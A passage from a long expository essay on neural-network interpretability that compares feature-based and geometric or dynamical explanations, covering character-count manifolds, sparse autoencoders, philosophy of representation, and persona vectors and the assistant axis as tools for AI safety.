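Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the two descriptions are dual, meaning that each can be translated into the other. The algebra is simple. Suppose the current token's activation is a sum of features, h = Σ zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and dᵢ is its direction, and the newline's activation is g = Σ yⱼeⱼ. The attention score is then

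hᵀMg = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ yⱼ (dᵢᵀ M eⱼ)

The bracketed terms are the connections of a circuit between the two sets of features. Adding up these connections gives the same score as rotating the curve, apart from whatever the features don't reconstruct.

The geometric description is also simpler. With ten features on each side, the circuit has 100 connections, while the geometric account needs only two curves and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail a "complexity tax". They still regard a correct feature-based description as an achievement, especially since a dictionary of features can be learned automatically. Describing the curve took much more of their time and required a variable whose values they could list. They relied on features alone for the parts of the computation that concerned word meanings.

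They also report that their early attempts to understand the model by probing and patching, without the feature graph, made little progress. They did not know to separate the line width from the current count, did not expect the model to store the width only on newline tokens, and began with probes that looked for a single direction. The graph supplied these missing facts, but it was not enough by itself. At first they saw dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could tell them apart only after measuring the features' activity on text with known widths.

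Patching worked better in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), a later study with two of the same authors. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. They replaced activations at the tokens that stated the length and found that layer 18 was the last layer where the model used length information from those tokens. Three attention heads in that layer responded increasingly strongly as the sentence approached its target length. The heads' inputs lay on two curves, one for the target and one for the current position, aligned much as in Haiku. The same heads helped the model predict the end of random character strings, DNA sequences and tweets. Patching was easier here because the prompt stated the length explicitly, so the researchers knew which variable to look for and where it entered the model,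 and because they already knew the geometry from Haiku.

### What open models show

Haiku's weights are not public, but other researchers have looked for the same curve in open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from a research group at the company T-Tech, compared several model families on text wrapped at 150 characters. Size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks. GPT-2-XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, got 19.7 per cent of the breaks right, while Pythia-410m, with about a quarter as many, got 63.8 per cent. Gemma-2-9B got 77.9 per cent.

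In every model except GPT-2, three principal components captured at least 93 per cent of the variance in the averages, and in the better models the averages formed a smooth curve in order of count. Position was easiest to read at layers 3 to 6 in most models, somewhat later than in Haiku. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve hardly changed when T-Tech kept only the part within the span of selected sparse-autoencoder features, so the manifold and feature descriptions agreed there too.

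The curve's exact shape is less informative, because PCA tends to turn any smooth sequence of points into waves that fit the length of the sequence. In the three best models, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines that the researchers supplied, so the number of turns may come more from PCA than from the model.

T-Tech did not intervene on the models, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues did in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They found a helix in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing its three dimensions greatly increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained a small addition to the model's weights to move its activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training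 on the correct answers.

A further test complicates this apparently strong support for the helix as an explanation. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, while copying activations from later layers recovered much more of the improvement. Training on the geometry must therefore have also changed something the helix does not describe.

The same thing happened with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had found that Llama answers these by adding 6 and 4 as decimal numbers, using circular representations that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, so it apparently doesn't do the sum on the visible ring of twelve months. Training only on the shapes of these representations raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, slightly better than training on the answers. Copying the improved shapes into the original model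 raised accuracy only to 37.3 per cent.

Not every ordered quantity forms a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined four tasks in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The average representations for nested bracket depth and table column lay mostly along one component, while those for code indentation took two or three components to capture. Those for the size of numbers in text took four or five and had no clear order, though a probe could partly read the size. The bracket result is weaker evidence for a curve than it seems, because in the smaller Gemma model the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart. A single outlier can put most of the variance on one component without any curve. Bassi and Tomar also tested whether removing the subspaces disrupted their probes, but not whether it changed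 what the models wrote.

### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

In Haiku, the features divided up the curve in an orderly way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, investigated whether sparse autoencoders generally do this. They began by extending the linear representation hypothesis. In their model, an activation vector is a sum

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

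with one term for each concept present. Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold for concept *i*, such as a particular day on a ring of weekdays, and fᵢ gives its position in activation space. If a manifold is a straight ray from the origin, its term is just a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, as in the original hypothesis. A direction is thus the simplest kind of manifold, and concepts still combine by addition.

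A dictionary can represent a manifold in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the flat space that contains the whole manifold. For example, three features with perpendicular directions can produce a ring if their strengths are

2 + cos θ, 2 + cos(θ − 120°) and 2 + cos(θ + 120°)

where θ is the position on the ring. All three features are active for every day of the week, and none of them stands for a particular day.

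In tiling, each feature instead covers a limited part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call one extreme shattering, where hardly any features overlap, as when a dictionary has one feature for each day. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no compact group accounts for the whole ring.

The researchers first trained autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when they could use about four features at a time. Allowing many more led to dilution. The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. To reconstruct a manifold well, these needed considerably more features than the manifold had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. Some of the features that represented years responded to a whole decade, while others responded to the last digit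 and so were active for one year in every ten. Someone who looked at only one of these features would learn little about how the model arranges time.

To recover the groups, the researchers studied which features are active together. Simply counting how often two features coincide would be misleading, because a feature that is nearly always active coincides with everything. They therefore fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

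p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that they tend to be active together, as in capture. A strongly negative one means that they exclude each other, as features for Monday and Thursday would. Both are signs that two features may belong to the same manifold.

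On three known manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), this method separated the groups well, whereas comparing the features' directions did not. The test used only three features per manifold, which the researchers had chosen using labels. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one related to measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues describe recovering groups this way as an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

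### Unstable dictionaries and weak steering

Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder on the same activations often produce different features, which critics take as evidence that the features are not real parts of the model. Bhalla and colleagues offer another explanation, that the runs may have divided the same manifold into features differently. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as a ring. Because a ring has no natural starting point, one run might place its features at the seven days and another between them. Both could reconstruct the ring equally well, so the choice of features would be partly arbitrary even though the ring would be a real part of the model.

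Dictionaries do divide some curves consistently. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes split the character count into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the features, since the count can't go below zero. If they are right, dictionaries should be more stable for quantities with a definite end point than for rings. Researchers could test this by training many dictionaries on both.

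The same reasoning may explain why changing a single feature often steers a model badly. Suppose the days form a ring of radius 1 centred on the origin, each day has its own feature direction, and the activation is at Monday. Adding the direction for Thursday at strength 1 moves the activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at less than half the normal radius. Adding it at strength 3 brings the activation close to Thursday's direction, but at more than twice the normal radius. Reaching Thursday's point on the ring also requires turning Monday's feature down. This could plausibly explain earlier failures, but it doesn't show that most of them involved curved concepts, since a feature can also steer badly because later layers don't use it.

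### Sequences stored by size

Translating between features and curves depends on features being directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks whose features are not directions. They trained GRUs, a type of gated recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 hidden units, and those of every size learned the task with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

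The largest networks gave each position in the sequence its own subspace, so the researchers could replace the third symbol, for example, without affecting the others. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position and stored the position in the size of the vector. A simplified version for the sequence A, B, C is

h = v_A + 0.1 v_B + 0.01 v_C

where each *v* is a symbol's direction. The output layer picks out the largest part, A. The network then receives A as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves B as the largest part, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

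A single position on the number line encodes all three digits of 472, and no direction along the line isolates the 7. Similarly, no linear subspace in the small networks contains only the second symbol. A linear probe and a nonlinear one both failed to read all the symbols at once, but a probe that removed the symbols one by one read them almost perfectly.

The researchers tested three accounts of the networks by trying to replace symbols in the final hidden state. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced exactly the intended sequence.

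| Account of the hidden state | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| The same directions at different sizes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The small networks still have features in the broad sense, since the researchers could find and change properties such as "the second symbol is B". But a dictionary of directions can't separate these features. The hidden states also have a definite shape, with clusters for the first symbol that contain smaller clusters for the second. A plot of this shape would not explain how the network reads the sequence, because that requires running the update rule. The clue to how it does so came from its gates, which closed gradually as it read, so each new symbol entered at a smaller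 size.

In the last row, replacing symbols by size also worked in the largest networks, even though those networks have a separate subspace for each position. The intervention could learn a different scale for each unit, which made it flexible enough to imitate the subspace code. A successful intervention can therefore fit more than one description of the same network.

Csordás and colleagues studied small networks on an artificial task and did not test whether transformers store anything this way. They suspect that transformers could, because language models also have to fit many features into limited space.

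### A small circuit beneath mixed activity

A dictionary of directions fails in the onion networks, but population analysis can also fail, even when a simple circuit exists. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) showed this with the task in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a display. Earlier analyses of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, and of trained networks, had found little suppression of the irrelevant property, although suppressing it would be a natural way to ignore it. They identified directions in which activity correlated with colour or motion, and both properties remained easy to read whether or not they were relevant.

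Langdon and Engel instead looked for a small circuit that could generate the activity. They described the activity of all the units, y, as

y = Qx

where x is the activity of a few hidden nodes and Q spreads each node's activity over the units. The nodes follow their own dynamics,

dx/dt = −x + ReLU(w_rec x + w_in u)

with task inputs u, input weights w_in and connections between nodes w_rec. The fitting procedure finds the connections and Q together, and requires the small circuit to make the correct choices as well as to match the activity.

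For a recurrent network with 50 units, a circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice, accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in new trials. The node for the motion context inhibited the colour nodes, and the node for the colour context inhibited the motion nodes, so the network did suppress the irrelevant property.

The fit used only the network's activity, so the researchers could check it independently against the network's connections. If W is the full matrix of recurrent weights, QᵀWQ should be close to w_rec, and the correlation between them was 0.89. The researchers could also translate a change to one connection in the small circuit into a pattern of changes across the network's weights. When they weakened the inhibition of colour in the motion context, colour began to influence the network's choices about motion, as expected from the circuit.

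They then explained why the earlier methods had missed the suppression. They trained a linear decoder to read the motion from the network's activity, and the irrelevant motion appeared at full strength along the decoder's direction. But stimulating the network along this direction hardly changed its choices, while equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion direction did change them. As with the sharpest belief-state probe, the direction that decoded best had little influence on behaviour.

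The method also found suppression in the monkeys' recordings, and the suppression was weaker when the animals chose wrongly. When the researchers fitted the same data without connections between nodes, most of the suppression disappeared, as in the earlier studies. The evidence from the monkeys is less secure, because nobody could stimulate those directions in the brain, and the fitted subspace accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in one animal and 7 per cent in the other.

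This is compatible with the explanation based on line attractors and selection vectors. Langdon and Engel found the same selection vectors in their networks, and interpret them as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The dynamical account describes how a small input moves the state, while the circuit also predicts the effect of changing a connection. However, to use the method, researchers must know the task's inputs and outputs in advance, which is much harder for a language model than for a network that judges colour and motion.

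### When one description can replace the other

For a known quantity such as a character count, researchers can check whether the two descriptions are interchangeable by rebuilding the curve from the features and comparing it with the original, as Gurnee and colleagues and T-Tech did. If the match is close and the next operation is linear, as it is when an attention head compares two vectors, every statement about rotating the curve can be restated as one about connections between features. If the rebuilt curve misses part of the original, or if the network stores information by size, the two descriptions are not interchangeable.

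Even when one description can be translated into the other, it can make something obvious that is hard to notice in the other. The shape of the curve implies that several boundary heads are needed, which would have been hard to guess from a list of connections. But Gurnee and colleagues had to look at what else the counting heads do to find that some of them also attend to "@@", a marker used in files that record changes to computer code. Inserting this marker into ordinary prose diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of line breaks, although most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The curve didn't reveal this failure because it was made from average activations on prose without such markers.

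Geometric analysis also needs a quantity to start from. The researchers could draw a curve of character counts because they knew each token's count. When nobody has thought to measure a quantity, a dictionary or a grouping method such as the Ising model can suggest it.

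## Do dynamical and geometric explanations avoid symbols and discrete parts?

Someone might prefer a curve to a set of features, even when both describe the same computation, because the curve seems to explain the computation without symbols or separate parts. The argument for this view has four premises.

1. A network's state is a list of numbers, and its update rule acts on those numbers whatever they stand for.
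2. The fixed points, paths and distances in activation space are enough to predict what the network will do.
3. Networks with different units and connections can share the same dynamics, so the prediction doesn't depend on any particular set of parts.
4. A description that predicts behaviour, and still holds when the parts change, explains that behaviour.

Acting on numbers does not distinguish the update rule from systems that use discrete features or symbols, since an attention head that compares two features also acts on numbers, and so does a laptop described by its voltages. Researchers could predict much of the sentiment networks' behaviour from their dynamics, but only by also using lists of favourable and unfavourable words. Ordinary training often leads different networks to the same fixed points, though researchers have also found networks that solve the same tasks without those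 fixed points. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether a description that met all these conditions would be an explanation.

### Neurons or spaces

David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two styles of explanation in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). The first, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, describes individual cells, what each one does and how they connect. For example, when a tap on the knee stretches a muscle, the muscle excites a sensory neuron, which excites a motor neuron, and the leg kicks. The second is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who described memories as attractors of a network. In this view, cognition is movement within a representational space, or a transformation from one such space to another, and neurons matter mainly because together they implement the space. Barack and Krakauer argue that the second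 style is better suited to explaining cognition.

Hopfield's own network can be explained through its dynamics or its discrete parts. Suppose it has 100 units, each either +1 or −1, and must store one pattern *p*. The designer sets the connection between units *i* and *j* to pᵢpⱼ. If 20 units start with the wrong value, each unit still receives more support for its correct value than for the wrong one, because about 80 of the others are right. All 100 units are correct after one step. This can be described either as the state moving to an attractor or as each unit adding up weighted inputs from the others, and the attractor exists because of the connections that set those weights.

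Barack and Krakauer's preferred view also keeps representations, since the movement takes place in a representational space. Others have tried to do without representations too.

### A governor with no speedometer

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that cognition might resemble a steam-engine governor more than a computer. James Watt adapted the governor from a device used in windmills to keep an engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

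Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the valve, make the adjustment and start again. Watt's device has no such sequence of steps. In simplified form, its arms obey the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. If the speed is constant, the arms settle where

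cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute. In the working engine, the angle also controls the valve that changes the speed, so the speed isn't constant, and speed and angle continuously affect each other.

Van Gelder concluded that the governor controls speed without representing it. He pointed out that engineers explain the device without using the word "representation". He also argued that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not be enough for representation, and that the two often don't correlate anyway because the arms lag behind the engine. His last argument was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too complex to describe as one standing for the other.

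Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, rejected all four arguments. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into a form that the valve could use. Anyone who wants to understand the governor has to know this, whether or not they call it representation. Bechtel agreed that a correlation between the arms' angle and the speed isn't enough for representation, but the valve also uses the angle. He argued that a lag only makes the angle a slightly inaccurate representation, like the reading on a slow thermometer, and that a state can stand in for something even if it helps to change that thing.

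The disagreement is partly about what counts as a representation. On van Gelder's definition, as Bechtel quotes it, a representation stands in for something through a general representational scheme. The arm angle belongs to such a scheme only in the weak sense that different angles correspond to different speeds. For Bechtel, the angle counts as a representation because one part of the device uses it for what it indicates.

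### Three claims that come apart

The governor is good evidence that a device can regulate something without symbols. Symbols here are separate tokens, such as words or digits, that a system can store and combine by rules.

The centrifugal governor is poor evidence that explanations can do without parts. Bechtel divides it into three components that work on different principles: steam pressure drives the engine, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. Whether the governor has representations depends on how "representation" is defined. "No symbols", "no discrete parts" and "no representations" are therefore separate claims, and different combinations of them are true of different trained networks.

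| System | Symbols | Separate parts | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt governor | None | Engine, spindle with arms, linkage | Disputed |
| Network that judges reviews | None needed for the running total | A line for the total, a plane for modifiers such as "not" | Position on the line stands for sentiment |
| Network that stores three bits | Eight discrete states, which it stores but does not combine | Three bits that can change independently | Each state stands for the latest pulses |
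| Small network that repeats sequences | Distinct symbols in a fixed order | No separate direction for each position | The hidden state stands for the sequence |

Van Gelder accepted some kinds of representation. In a passage that Bechtel quotes, he and Robert Port allow that states, attractors and trajectories can all represent things. They wrote that a dynamical system differs from a computer because its rules apply to numerical states and not to representations as such. But this doesn't separate dynamics from features, because the rules that connect features in a neural network also apply to numbers.

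### When does a dynamical model explain?

Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribes it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The model's variables should correspond to parts of the mechanism or their activities, and the mathematical relations between variables should correspond to causal relations.

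One of their examples is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements. If people move their two index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, they suddenly switch to moving them symmetrically, both inwards and then both outwards. The model describes this with a single variable, the phase difference φ between the fingers:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

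Symmetrical movement (φ = 0) and parallel movement (φ = 180 degrees) are both fixed points. Since the equation gives a rate of change, a fixed point is stable if the slope of the right-hand side is negative there. The slope is −a − 4b at 0 and a − 4b at 180 degrees. With a and b positive, symmetrical movement is always stable, but parallel movement is stable only while b is greater than a/4. If b/a falls below 1/4 as the fingers speed up, the model predicts the switch.

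By Kaplan and Craver's standard, this equation does not explain the switch, because a and b don't correspond to any identified muscles or neural connections. Accurate predictions don't make it an explanation, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it.

Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replied that some good explanations don't fit this requirement. Her example is a simple mathematical model of neurons that can start firing at very low rates. Neurons with different ion channels behave this way, and mathematicians can show that their detailed models reduce to the same simple one. The reduction explains why the differences don't matter, which a list of one neuron's channels would not. Ross calls this a minimal-model explanation, a term from the philosopher Robert Batterman.

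The reply suits questions about many networks at once. The wiring of one LSTM doesn't explain why LSTMs and GRUs both learn line attractors when they judge reviews. But Ross's example includes a mathematical demonstration that the details are irrelevant. The comparison of thousands of recurrent networks is a weaker basis for ignoring them, because it found a regularity by experiment, and the regularity had exceptions.

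Another reply is to accept the mechanist requirement but question how small a part has to be. Bassett and Bertolero, in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, argue that mechanisms exist at every scale, so a brain region can be a part just as a neuron can. If so, a direction or plane in activation space might also qualify, as long as it has a definite causal role. They also warn against inferring that role from damage alone. A dirt bike stops if its chain breaks, but the chain only transmits force that the engine generates. Similarly, if a model fails when a researcher deletes a subspace, the model depends on something in that subspace, but the deletion doesn't show what it contributes.

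### The parts behind a line attractor

A line attractor in a recurrent network meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement more easily than the finger model does, because a researcher can compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors from the weights. In a plain tanh network, the influence of unit *j* on unit *i* near a fixed point is

Jᵢⱼ = (1 − hᵢ²) Wᵢⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ is the connection from *j* to *i* and hᵢ is the activation of unit *i*. A standard result then gives the effect of each connection on the network's memory. If the selection vector ℓ and the storage direction r have a dot product of 1, a small change δ in Jᵢⱼ changes the eigenvalue by about

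ℓᵢ rⱼ δ

The earlier two-unit network, with r = (1, 0), ℓ = (1, 1) and an eigenvalue of exactly 1, is a simple test of the formula. According to the formula, adding a connection of −0.01 from the first unit to the second should lower the eigenvalue to 0.99. The exact value is 0.9898, so the stored value now decays with a time constant of about 97 steps. Weakening the connection from the second unit to the first, from 0.5 to 0.49, leaves the eigenvalue at 1, as the formula predicts, but the network now stores only 98 per cent of a push to the second unit.

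The dynamical terms therefore refer to causes that a researcher can locate and change, which answers the objection that they are mere redescription. But the explanation still depends on the network's parts, whose joint effect it summarises. The summary is valuable because the formula gives a million separate sensitivities for a network of 1,000 units, and no one could follow that many as a circuit.

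Other dynamical descriptions match the operations of networks less closely. For example, the contractive maps that Chytas and Singh fitted to a language model's states don't correspond to any known operation of the model's layers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a related test. They call an explanation faithful to a model if it correctly predicts the model's intermediate states at each layer, not just its final outputs. For a recurrent network, the analogous test compares the explanation's states with the network's at each step. By that standard, the linear approximation of the sentiment LSTM is fairly faithful over one step but not over a whole review. The extended bag-of-words model agrees with the GRU only in accuracy, so it remains unclear whether the two pass through corresponding states.

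Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat features as variables that researchers posit to explain behaviour, much as physicists posited particles they could not see. They don't require features to be directions, so a position on a curve could be a feature. Under this broad definition, dynamical and geometric explanations would still use features, even if they avoided a particular kind.

### Discrete states and chosen labels

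Continuous dynamics can also produce discrete states. The network that stores three bits has eight stable fixed points, and each of its three inputs can receive a positive or negative pulse. A table of 48 entries, one for each combination of stored state and pulse, therefore predicts the next state. This table describes a finite-state machine, a basic model in computer science. It leaves out the path between states and what happens when a pulse is too weak, but engineers leave out the same things when they describe a memory chip. A computer's memory cell is also a continuous physical system with two stable voltages and an unstable point between them, like the single tanh unit with a weight of 1.5.

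Finding fixed points is therefore not evidence against symbols. The sentiment network and a memory chip both have dynamics, but they differ because the network's total can take any value in a range.

The analyst introduces further divisions by choosing which variables to hold fixed and what to call the axes. To find where the governor's arms settle, engineers hold the engine's speed constant, although the governor's purpose is to change it. Researchers do the same when they hold a network's input constant to search for fixed points. The axis names "sentiment" and "intensity" are human concepts, and another analyst might have described the same plane with different ones. The claim that the network is judging sentiment depends on this choice of name, even though the movement along the axis does not.

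Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related objection to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had proposed that two people share a concept if it has a similar position in each person's neural state space. They argued that positions are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions, and that we can't know this without already knowing that the dimensions mean the same thing. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell avoided the need for shared dimensions by comparing the distances between points within each space, much as representational similarity analysis does. They found similar distances in networks that classified colours, even when the networks had different numbers of hidden units or received the colours in different codes. But distances alone don't determine what the points mean. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, moving every label one place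 round leaves all the distances between days unchanged.

### What a network does without representing it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, in which some state inside the system stands for the thing represented, from tacit ones. A system with a tacit representation behaves as though it had the information, but no separate state contains it. Watt's governor has a tacit target speed. The dimensions of its arms and linkage determine the speed at which the engine settles, but no part registers the desired speed and compares it with the actual one.

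In the sentiment networks, position on the line explicitly represents the total so far, and displacement into the modifier plane represents that a word such as "not" has just occurred. But no hidden state represents the rule that "not" reverses the words after it. The network follows the rule because the same input has a different effect when the state is off the line.

A regress argument shows that some knowledge has to be tacit. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts P and accepts that if P then Q, but refuses to conclude Q. Achilles writes down the missing rule, that anyone who accepts both must accept Q. The tortoise accepts this too, but asks for another rule that says to apply it. However many rules Achilles adds, the tortoise never has to draw the conclusion. So a reasoner must at some point follow a rule without consulting another one.

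The same applies to a neural network. A feature for negation has no effect unless later computations respond to it. If a second feature represented how to respond, something would have to respond to that feature too, so eventually the weights have to produce the response directly. Even a perfect list of features or a perfect map of the network's activations would therefore leave out the update rule, which is part of the explanation.

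This is a problem for the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features, because a harmful tendency might come from how the model responds to many ordinary features and have no feature of its own. The argument doesn't show that any particular tendency is like this. Researchers have found many explicit representations, and it takes experiments to find out whether a model has one for a given goal. Tacit rules also still involve parts, because the weights that produce them are parts of the network.

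We also risk finding tacit knowledge everywhere. A stone rolling downhill behaves as though it wanted to reach the bottom. Attributing a target speed to the governor is more informative than attributing a goal to the stone, because it predicts that the engine will return close to that speed after the load changes. The stone can't compensate for obstacles in a comparable way, so it stops in the first hollow.

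### More than decodability

Two papers from 2026 try to clarify what scientists mean when they say that neural activity represents something. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four properties. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages could use, and later stages may actually use it. A rat's brain might carry clear information about the texture of a maze's walls, even if that information doesn't help the rat find food. The retina carries useful information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs much more processing.

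Linear probes and representational similarity analysis test whether information is available in a usable format. They rely on assumptions about which information matters and what later stages can read. Researchers generally have to intervene to show that the system actually uses the information. Baker and colleagues give the example of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Electrical stimulation there makes people see face-like images, and damage can impair face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

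Neural stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations, which a correlation between distance tables does not test. Researchers take activity from one network, insert it into another and run the second network's remaining layers. If performance hardly suffers, the second network can use the first one's representations.

According to Baker and colleagues, not every purpose requires evidence that a network uses the information it contains. An engineer building a new classifier on top of the network only needs the information to be there in a convenient form. But explaining what the original network does requires evidence of use. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this requirement, because replacing it changed where the model broke lines. The direction that best decoded belief states in the small Mess3 transformer does not, because moving the activations along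 it had almost no effect.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, propose a partly different list: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Functionality again means that later processes use the response. The first two have simple definitions in information theory. If *s* is the feature and *r* the neural response, then

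sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Here H measures uncertainty and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity is 1 if the response reveals the feature completely. Specificity is 1 if only the feature makes the response vary. Invariance means other features don't affect the response.

These measures treat easy and hard features more equally than variance does. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard feature, the four equally likely stimuli produce four distinct responses, so H(r) is 2 bits, and each feature accounts for 1 bit. Without noise, both features therefore have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, although the easy feature has ten times the variance.

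The result still depends on which features the researcher considers. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to redness has a sensitivity to ripeness of 1, but this falls to 0 if colour and ripeness are independent. A researcher who doesn't think to vary colour separately from ripeness will mistake neurons that represent redness for neurons that represent ripeness.

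It must also be possible for a representation to be wrong. Bechtel discusses a study of cells in the frog's retina that respond to small, dark, moving shapes. In a pond, these cells carry equally good information about small moving shapes and about insects. Researchers called them bug detectors because the frog uses them to catch bugs. If the cells detect bugs, responding to a moving pellet is a mistake, but if they merely detect small moving shapes, the same response is correct.

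The same question applies to the line attractor in the sentiment networks. Position on the line might represent how favourable a review is or only the balance of good and bad words, and these nearly always agree. They differ for a sarcastic review such as "Wonderful, another kettle that leaks." If the state moves towards the favourable end, its position matches the balance of words but misrepresents the review. The training labels recorded whether reviewers liked what they bought, which is a reason to call this a mistake, just as the frog's need for food is a reason to call snapping at a pellet a mistake.

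## What have these methods contributed to AI safety so far?

The population methods with the clearest uses in AI safety so far are among the simplest, because they reduce a model's activity to a single direction. One such approach is representation engineering, named after a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues. According to He and colleagues, it derives from the Hopfieldian view of the brain, in which cognition is movement through representational spaces. Researchers who use it start from a whole concept, such as honesty, and try to find and edit the model's representation of it without first working out features and circuits. They typically compare activations on two sets of examples that differ in the concept, which gives them a direction but little information about the space around it.

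In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this comparison for character traits. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). To find a vector for "evil", for example, the researchers have the model answer questions under instructions to be evil or kind, then subtract the average activation for the kind answers from the average for the evil ones. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait, and measuring the activations along the vector shows whether the trait is getting stronger. Each vector describes one trait, so the method doesn't use the shape that the traits form together.

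### A map of 275 characters

Developers train a chat model to play a helpful assistant, but the model can also play many other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied where the assistant lies among them in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used another language model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a hive, with five sets of instructions for each. Each model they studied answered 240 questions under each set of instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. A separate model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations for each role, treating full and partial role-play separately, and applied PCA to the resulting vectors, which numbered 377 to 463 for each model.

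Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end of the first component, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along this component correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. The models agreed less on later components, and Gemma's third had almost nothing in common with the third in the other two. When the researchers added the model's default character to the map, it was almost at one end of the first component but well away from both ends of the next nine.

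This finding is geometric, but the map's components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in the activations during ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

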